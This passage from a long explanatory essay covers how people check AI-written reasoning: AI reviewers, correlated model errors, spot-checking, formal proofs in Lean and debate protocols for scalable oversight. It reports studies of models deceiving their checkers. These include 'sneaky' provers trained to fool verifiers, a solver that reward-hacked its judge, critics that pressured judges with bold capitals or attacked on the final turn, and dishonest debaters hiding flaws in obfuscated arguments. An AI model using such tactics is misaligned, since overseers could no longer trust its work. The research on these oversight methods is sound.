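Another option is to have the person judge a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this can be easier than judging the original answer, partly because people are better at comparing two things than at rating one on its own. In scientific peer review, whether reviewers catch an AI's errors or pass them on is still an open question, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

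### False alarms and missed errors

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed that 263 were real. They considered only 86 substantive, so a person reviewing the list would find a substantive mistake in about one of every four entries. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the checker found 60% of them.

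Asking an AI reviewer for more detail can increase its false alarms. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs. They rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix any problem. But when they correctly rejected a program, their fixes passed the tests 93% of the time.

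An AI reviewer can save work even if most of the steps it flags are sound. In the earlier example of a 300-step report with three errors, suppose the reviewer flags 70% of the wrong steps and 5% of the sound ones. It flags about 17 steps, of which about two are wrong. For a person checking those 17, about one step in eight is wrong instead of one in a hundred, which should also make the errors easier to notice. But the 283 steps the reviewer didn't flag still contain 0.9 errors on average.

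*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar trade-off when 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer. But 92.3% of the human's points were correct, and the AI reviewers' accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

Omissions seem to be the hardest errors for AI reviewers to find, as they are for people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so combining the systems' lists may also have added many entries to sort through.

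An AI reviewer can also reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested models on long solutions in subjects such as medicine, law and programming, for which experts had written notes on the errors. Some models recognised flawed solutions about equally well but differed widely in how often they could name the flaw. A person should therefore check the named error before trusting the rejection.

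Flaws were especially hard to identify when an explanation reached the right verdict about a program through bad reasoning. Human programmers identified the flaw recorded in the experts' notes in 26% of those cases, compared with 60% when the verdict was wrong. Some of the disagreement may come from ambiguity about which flaw was the main one. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the difficulty probably persists, because an obviously wrong conclusion gives any reviewer a reason to look for the mistake.

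Errors also become harder to catch as the models that write the text improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Using a more capable checker helped little on the hardest problems. A team should therefore retest its AI reviewer when it changes the model that writes the text.

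On harder problems, the checkers also rejected more correct answers. They tended to work out their own solution and compare, and on hard problems 39% of the false rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. People who work out a result before reading the model's version can make the same error, because a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two is wrong.

What an AI reviewer has already seen may also affect its judgment. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system for working on open mathematical problems, reports that a critic with access to the earlier history accepted incomplete versions of one proof seven times, while a critic without that history rejected them all. In a larger test, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between a model's reviews in a new session and its reviews in the session where it had written the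 text. Starting a new session takes almost no effort, so it is still worth doing.

### Mistakes that the author and reviewer share

An AI reviewer is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares a and b of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept

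ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would accept 0.5% of false claims. If the second model made errors only where the first did, the overlap would be 5%. With a correlation of 0.26, it would be about 2.2%. If the first model wrote the text and the second reviewed it, the reviewer would pass about 22% of the false claims that the author accepted, compared with 5% if the errors were independent.

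People often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a reviewer from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using simple detectors that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one detector, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another detector the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own accuracy also mattered, so a less accurate reviewer from another family could easily be the worse choice. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's writing, where errors may be more correlated.

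A reviewer can detect one kind of shared error without knowing the right answers, by putting a doubtful premise and its opposite to each model separately. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that 61 is smaller than 72, they must share a mistake. This check won't catch models that consistently accept the false version and reject the true one.

Other results give more support for using several models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether AI agents' work met lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Song planted 150 errors in 30 texts and programs by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't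 significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem could grow as models improve. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. These studies measure different things, but they suggest that a different model is useful for adding suspected errors to the list. If several models agree that a text has no errors, their agreement should count for much less than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

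### Checking a random sample

People can also reduce their work by checking only a random sample of the steps. If one of n steps is wrong and the reviewer checks k of them, the probability of missing the error is 1 − k/n. A reviewer who checks 20 steps of a 200-step text therefore has a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer would need to check 190 steps, which saves very little work.

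Sampling works much better when a text contains many errors, because the reviewer has to find only one to learn that the text is unreliable.

| Wrong steps among 200 | Chance that 20 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 11% |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong step they check. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of them, the probability of missing the single error is 1 − 0.7 × 20/200, or 0.93.

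Spot checks are a sensible way to judge a long list of citations or a table of copied figures, where one mistake does limited harm and the reviewer wants to know how careful the work was. Even there, a sample can miss many errors. A text with 26 wrong steps out of 200 would still pass 20 random checks about 5% of the time. For a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the result, a clean sample is nearly worthless. A reviewer of a mixed report could check every premise the conclusion depends on and take a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be random, because picking steps that look doubtful will make the whole text seem worse than it is.

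Sampling is also a poor way to find out whether an AI screen rejects valid work. In the example with 1,000 proofs, OSVerify rejects about 551 invalid proofs and 2.5 valid ones. Someone who read 50 of the rejected proofs at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a valid one. A more efficient test is to run proofs already known to be valid through the screen and count how many it rejects.

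### Training models to write text that is easier to check

Developers can train the model that writes the reasoning to write more clearly, instead of improving the reviewer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier model to predict whether solutions were correct. They trained a larger model both as a "helpful" prover, which learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and as a "sneaky" prover, which learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. They repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier had to learn to resist increasingly deceptive solutions.

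As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same process can therefore make text easier to check or better at misleading people, depending on what the developer rewards. According to Recchia and colleagues, the experiments used grade-school mathematics, and the clearer solutions were modestly less accurate.

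Recchia and colleagues pointed out that if people's checking gets worse on harder problems, the problems may be harder to follow, or the helpful prover may be resorting to bad arguments that sound convincing. These results leave that question open. Whether people reached the right verdict isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, which is one reason *FindTheFlaws* records the errors themselves. Nie and colleagues later trained the reviewer, teaching OSVerify's validator to tell serious errors from minor or invented ones. This doesn't make the proof any easier for a person to read.

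### What was left for people in two proofs

In 2026, two mathematicians described how much work remained after AI systems had written and reviewed a proof. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) is about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that repeatedly changes how much weight it gives each training example. Researchers had asked in 2012 whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the main arguments for a counterexample, and Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and criticised GPT-5.4 Pro's attempts in fresh conversations.

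Developing the construction took about two weeks, and verifying it took over a month. Wang attributes the long review mainly to gaps and ambiguities in the models' presentation. The AI critiques reduced the number of false claims of success but didn't catch every error. People also had to choose which approaches to pursue, such as looking for a counterexample after several proof attempts had failed.

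A computer program checked the finite calculations with exact arithmetic, and a second implementation repeated the main inequalities. Both worked from the same mathematical specification, so a mistake in it would have affected both. Wang therefore listed each of the 16 computed statements next to the part of the proof that used it, so readers could check that they matched. Wang later used newer models to simplify the construction and the proof, which reduced the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions that needed checking.

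*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) presents a proof that people had not yet fully checked. Kac's walk is a sequence of random rotations in n-dimensional space, each in a plane defined by two randomly chosen coordinate axes. The theorem is that the number of steps needed to randomise the orientation grows in proportion to n², without the extra logarithmic factor in the best earlier bound. Liu spent about three days developing the proof with OpenAI's Codex and about another day repairing and auditing it. Some of the AI agents searched for counterexamples to intermediate claims, and Liu removed the claims that failed. A collaborator then ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5.

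Liu treated agreement among the AI agents as a reason to keep checking, not as proof. In the 29 August 2026 version, Liu reports reviewing the theorem's statement, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions, but not every line of several technical derivations. Liu therefore calls the paper a preliminary proof report and asks readers to report errors.

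## Formal proof and what people still have to check

Readers of Liu's paper still have to go through several technical derivations themselves, because AI audits can miss errors. A formal proof would spare them that work, because it is written in a language strict enough for a program to check every inference. People still have to check that the theorem as written matches what its author meant, that nobody added extra assumptions, and that the checking program can be trusted.

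Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular one among mathematicians. Its main library, Mathlib, contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Formalising a proof used to be very slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human labour to formalise. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalised that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

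### What the machine checks

Lean treats a proof as an object that must match its statement. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To infer B, the author applies this function to a proof of A. A small program called the kernel checks this step and rejects it if the author supplies a proof of something other than A.

Lean's small trusted kernel can check untrusted proofs, wherever they come from. According to the lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), this design makes Lean a natural fit for AI. The model can guess, backtrack and write ugly code, because only the finished proof has to pass the kernel's check.

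Lean also accepts axioms, which are statements without proofs. Someone could add a famous conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. Any other axiom is a premise that the reader has to judge. The tool Comparator automates part of this check. Its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, shows how to specify the theorem to be proved and the axioms the proof may use.

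### A valid theorem that says too little

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that gaps between neighbouring primes never exceed some fixed size, and the model reorders a few words when it writes the formal statement.

- Intended statement: there is a number B such that, for every prime p, the next prime is at most p + B.
- Formal statement: for every prime p, there is a number B such that the next prime is at most p + B.

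The formal statement is true but almost trivial, because B can be different for each prime. For example, the next prime after 23 is 29, so B = 6 works there. The intended statement, that a single B works for every prime, is false. For any n above 1, the numbers from n! + 2 to n! + n are all composite, since n! + k is divisible by k for each k from 2 to n, so gaps between primes can be arbitrarily large. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but a reader told only that "the theorem is checked in Lean" could wrongly believe the intended statement.

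*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports a milder version of this slip in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Under the theorem, the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where π/√18 is about 0.74. The intended statement has one constant c for all packings, but the proof allowed a different c for each. At radius 100, the bound is about 0.75 if c is 1, but about 10.74 if c is 1,000, which is useless because no density exceeds 1. Both versions still give the right limit for any single packing as r grows, so the error doesn't affect the conjecture itself.

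People tend to discover that a formal statement is too strong when they try to prove it, but they can miss mistakes that make it too weak. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for example, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes out Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no valid proof of it will compile.

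The formal theorem may also be different from the one in the paper. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise.

Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, and the statements made up 0.263% of the total. But those statements used 218 new definitions, many of them for notions that Mathlib already defines, and a reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. Four weeks after the release, mathematicians still hadn't settled whether the 223-line statement of one result, a counterexample to a conjecture of Connes,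 meant what was intended. OpenAI recorded the release as reviewed by AI agents.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, because the program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. This seems right, but programs can still provide evidence. If a definition is correct, certain familiar facts about it should be provable, so a failure to prove one is a reason to recheck the definition.

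### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quotes his four-page note, which doesn't contain the proof. Alpöge released the proof only as a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

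The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), where s is a complex number. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and this function extends smoothly (in the sense of complex analysis) to every other s except 1 in exactly one way. The hypothesis is that whenever ζ(s) = 0, the real part of s is ½, unless s is one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Even this short statement was easy to get wrong. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean assigns one because its functions need a value everywhere. If that arbitrary value had been 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that two mathematicians noticed this problem in an early formal version. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value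 is about −0.98, and Mathlib's statement now excludes s = 1. Their paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), described the formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof.

The day after Alpöge's release, the developers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The table combines their checks with one by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein.

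| Question | Who or what settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory | They had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the archive prove that exact statement? | Two comparison programs | Both found that it does |
| Does the proof use extra axioms? | Lean's list of axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Does every inference hold? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers | All accepted the proof |
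| Can the checkers be trusted? | People, with help from proofs about the checkers | Two checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof |

A reader who wants to check the result can read Mathlib's statement and the definitions behind it, look at the list of axioms, and decide whether to trust the checkers, without having to read the 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on.

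This was a favourable case because other people had written the statement in advance. Fukui sensibly suggests that a statement chosen by the proof's own author deserves more scrutiny. Most open problems are also harder to state formally. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib already contained.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

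In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, teaching and using it, and that long mechanical verifications can't earn trust this way. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's October release. They don't discuss the Riemann proof, but it is a good test of their three objections.

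DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is that a flawless proof can prove the wrong statement. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hole sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. The 38 incomplete OpenAI formalisations support this objection. Euler's formula supports it less well, since a definition that allowed sealed holes would make the formula false, and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. The bigger risk is a definition so narrow that the theorem becomes easy. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, the repeated revision of definitions will never end in a clean result, but the Riemann proof contradicts this.

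The second objection, regress, is that someone has to check the checker. DeMillo and Lipton list several things a reader must trust, including the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the Lean compiler and the kernel. Readers don't need to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model found it, and the translation matters only for the statement and its definitions. They do have to trust the kernel, which DeMillo and Lipton report accepted invalid AI-generated proofs in 2026, including a widely publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. They also report that an independently written checker, nanoda, missed the errors, so separate checkers can share mistakes, just as AI reviewers can.

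Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers, 36 at the latest count, and by writing some that come with proofs of their own correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one of these, which the community then used on the Riemann proof. Breitner has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Some trust is still needed, because the proof that the checker is correct assumes standard set theory and runs on ordinary computers. But what is left to trust is small and public, and many people are looking for faults in it.

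DeMillo and Lipton also warn that an undetected false theorem in a shared library could let people prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. The risk is serious, but the damage can be repaired. After fixing a bug, people can run the whole library through the corrected kernel and see which proofs fail, which they can't do with a century of refereed papers.

The third objection, utility, is that even a perfect proof is of little use if nobody can read it. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine-verified proof conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", while a good proof gives people techniques they can use elsewhere. That one bit can still be valuable. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's archive also proves for the functions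 that matter here. People can now rely on the test without understanding any of the proof. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that people can't learn from that bit how to prove anything else.

### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) makes a similar argument without disputing that the proofs are correct. (Technical debt is a programmers' term for the later work that quick, messy code creates.) Cohn thinks the main value of solving an open problem is the insight it brings. AI solutions may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, and going through one carefully can be very unpleasant. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a result than for discovering it.

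One reply is that correctness and understanding are separate goals, and one can come before the other. Knowing that a proof is correct also makes it easier to study, since a reader who gets stuck can assume that the step works and ask why. According to Fukui, Alpöge himself wrote that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who reads a proof line by line also checks, in passing, that the theorem makes sense. When a kernel checks the proof instead, someone has to check the theorem separately.

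Another reply is that people and models can rewrite a checked proof, and the kernel will catch any step they break. Five days after the Riemann release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. A version meant to be more readable is longer, at 300,000 lines. Progress on explaining the proof in ordinary prose has been slower. Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide on 22 November, written with three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

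Rewriting probably answers Cohn's worry for famous theorems, because they attract volunteers. It is a less convincing answer when hundreds of results are released together, since most may never find a patient reader. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman adds that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Unlike with most authorities, readers can test this one by repeating the check, though they may need a large computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory while checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he finished on one with 96 cores.

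### Why most reports need other checks

Trying to formalise an argument can be useful even when the attempt fails. Fukui, a psychiatrist, wrote a 60-page attempted proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. One step assumed that an expression which isn't a square as a formula never takes a square value. That doesn't follow, since t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial but equals 1 when t = 0. To formalise the proof in Lean, Fukui had to state this hidden premise explicitly, and the manuscript turned out to contain no proof of it.

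In a formal version of the hospital memo about the triage tool, the theorem would be that if the memo's figures are right and the hospital pays $50 less for each hour saved, the hospital gains $150,000 a year. The proof would fail without the premise about pay, so the author would have to state it. But the kernel would accept the theorem even if the tool saved no time, because it doesn't check whether the premises are true.

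Many inferences in reports aren't deductive, such as inferring that injuries will fall in this town because they fell in a neighbouring one. An author could make the kernel accept this inference by adding the premise that the two towns will respond in the same way, but the reviewer would then have to judge that premise. This is partly why VeriCoT, which translates a model's reasoning into logic, could verify so few answers about tax law.

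Formal proof is more useful for software, where people can state precisely what a program should do. But Kallel and El Louadi note that proving a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification captures the security people need. For studies based on data, Fukui suggests that the nearest equivalent is to publish the data and let others rerun the analysis. Rerunning the hospital trial's analysis would reproduce the 15-minute figure, but someone would still have to notice that staff had measured it only on visits for minor complaints.

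## Arguments whose errors step-by-step checking does not find

Most long arguments can't be run through a proof checker, so reviewing them depends on someone finding the bad step. Sometimes nobody can, even when both sides of a dispute know that the conclusion is false. In other arguments the doubtful step is easy to find, but people tend to misjudge it. Much of the work on both problems comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

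### Errors that neither side can locate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two models argue over an answer, and a judge who knows less than either decides who won. Barnes and Christiano tried this with people in all the roles in *Debate update* (2020). The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had correctly answered all five critical-reasoning questions in a screening test but missed at least one easy physics question. They could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves.

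In early debates, a dishonest debater could be evasive or change what a statement meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters state separate claims and narrow the debate to one disputed claim at a time. Debaters could also question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, which exposed shifts of meaning. Even with these changes, a dishonest debater could often give an argument with a fatal error somewhere among its many steps, and the honest debater couldn't tell where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

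As far as the researchers could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying, and checking every step seemed to be the only way to find the flaw. But they reported examples rather than success rates, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes suggested that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that drew on more independent lines of evidence.

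Arithmetic gives a simpler example. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, even when finding its factors would take far more computing power than anyone has. Suppose such a number is the product of two primes, but a debater argues that it is prime by dividing the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and stating, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of the 1,000 statements is false, but neither can tell which.

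The honest debater can object that some step must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is right. Checking a random sample of the steps won't settle the dispute, because the sample will probably miss a single error. Suppose a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one wrong step. If a perfect check of 50 random steps finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

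Honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. One already had around 30 claims when the debater had written less than half of it. For the honest side to win on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

The objection is stronger if the honest debater can show that the opponent would have found an error if there were one. Mathematicians would probably notice a false lemma in a proof that a primality test works, so their failure to find one is informative. But they couldn't find a factor in the 1,000 ranges even if one existed, so their failure to find it is uninformative. Experts may sense from experience which situation they are in, but they can't explain it to a layperson. A clean review of a long report is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the checkers were likely to notice an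 error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

### Following one path through a large argument

Debate is appealing because a person has to judge only a tiny part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the calculation, and the second disputes one step that calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the program.

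If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is four levels deep, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom. The debaters choose one claim to follow at each level, and the person judges only the last one. This works well when the critic knows where the error is. If one bottom claim is false and the critic can only guess which, the debate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it.

An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), avoids this problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the opponent uses exponentially more. But for a hard question, the argument may be too long to write.

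### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol keeps the single path but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. It gives the two models different jobs:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
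3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

At each level, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability its new estimates imply. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of any discrepancy and loses points for getting it wrong. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. At the last level, the person's judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

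To see why this helps, suppose the argument about the large number uses ten ranges, and neither model knows which one contains the factor. The estimator gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9 and adds that exactly one of them is false. The prover picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low. If a person could settle the claim at once, the prover would be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, and would be wrong once in ten and lose 0.9. The average gain is

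0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" gains nothing on average either. The estimator wins without locating the flaw, because its doubt is the right size.

An estimator might instead try to defeat a true claim by giving it a low probability. An honest prover can then follow the most underrated subclaim at each level down, until the estimator has to correct itself or a person rules in the prover's favour. Points are worth more at lower levels, so the estimator loses more in the end than it gained earlier.

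The estimator has one way out, which is to spread its doubt thinly. Take a proof with 12 steps, all of them correct and all necessary. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that it could equally well be any of them. It then rejects the whole proof while doubting each step by only about 8%, so the prover has no large error to point to. The protocol's guarantee for honest provers therefore needs a condition called stability. Let ε be the highest probability that the answer to any one subclaim is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related,

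probability that the answer to the main claim is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

For the 12-step proof, ρ is 12. It is smaller for a claim that most of 12 studies support a drug, when 8 of them do. At least two of the 8 would have to fail for the claim to be false. If exactly two always failed, each study would fail with a probability of only 1/4, so ρ is 4. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same proportions for a whole scientific literature.) The protocol helps more when ρ is smaller. With three levels, training needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to produce a useful signal about the drug, and 12³ = 1,728 for the chain of steps. For the chain, the protocol is no better than choosing which steps to check at random.

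Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a positive score against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, whether or not its argument is stable, some estimator keeps the prover's average score low without using vastly more computation. The protocol tends to reject fragile arguments, so it wrongly rejects some arguments in order to avoid wrongly accepting others.

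The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so it can't be run. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Irving adds, in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving, that the estimator needs roughly the same knowledge as the prover, so a much stronger prover could still hide things from it.

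An early version of the proof had a hidden error in how it defined stability, which made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now coauthors of the paper, found and fixed it.

Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it settles the original question from 2020, which was how to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. A protocol that rejects fragile arguments of both kinds doesn't do that. This doubt seems right, and Brown-Cohen and Irving themselves leave open how many real questions have stable arguments. The result still suggests that when a report's conclusion rests on a single chain of 30 steps, asking the model for a separate line of evidence may help reviewers more than checking the chain again.

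### What happened when researchers trained models to debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models with the prover-estimator rules. They used questions about long passages of text and very small models by current standards, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models didn't learn the game. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 0.5 every time. Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws, and they don't think the result refutes the theory. But it suggests that training models under rules that reward honesty in theory won't necessarily make them honest.

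Simpler debates have worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes training a model to solve mathematics problems using only rewards from another model acting as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its scores kept rising after its accuracy started to fall. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. For example, if those two methods reached 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would reach about 69%.

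The critics, however, learned to pressure the judge by writing in capitals and bold type and insisting that the solution contained an irrefutable flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of the critiques because the solver's accuracy otherwise collapsed. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports similar results. Solutions improved during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. Some critics agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

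Other studies suggest when debate helps. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat advice from one side only when the judge was capable enough. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, extra rounds made judges harder to fool, but improving the critic along with the solver added little.

These judges were models, and people might be better at resisting hostile critiques. But people also became stricter when they read arguments for and against an answer, so a hostile critique could easily lead them to reject correct answers. The mathematics problems had known answers and fairly short solutions, so the results show little about errors that nobody can locate.

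### When people misjudge the steps themselves

Every form of debate ends with a judgement about something small, and the theory assumes that this judgement is good. It probably is when the judgement is about the version of a software library. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the assumption fails for important parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

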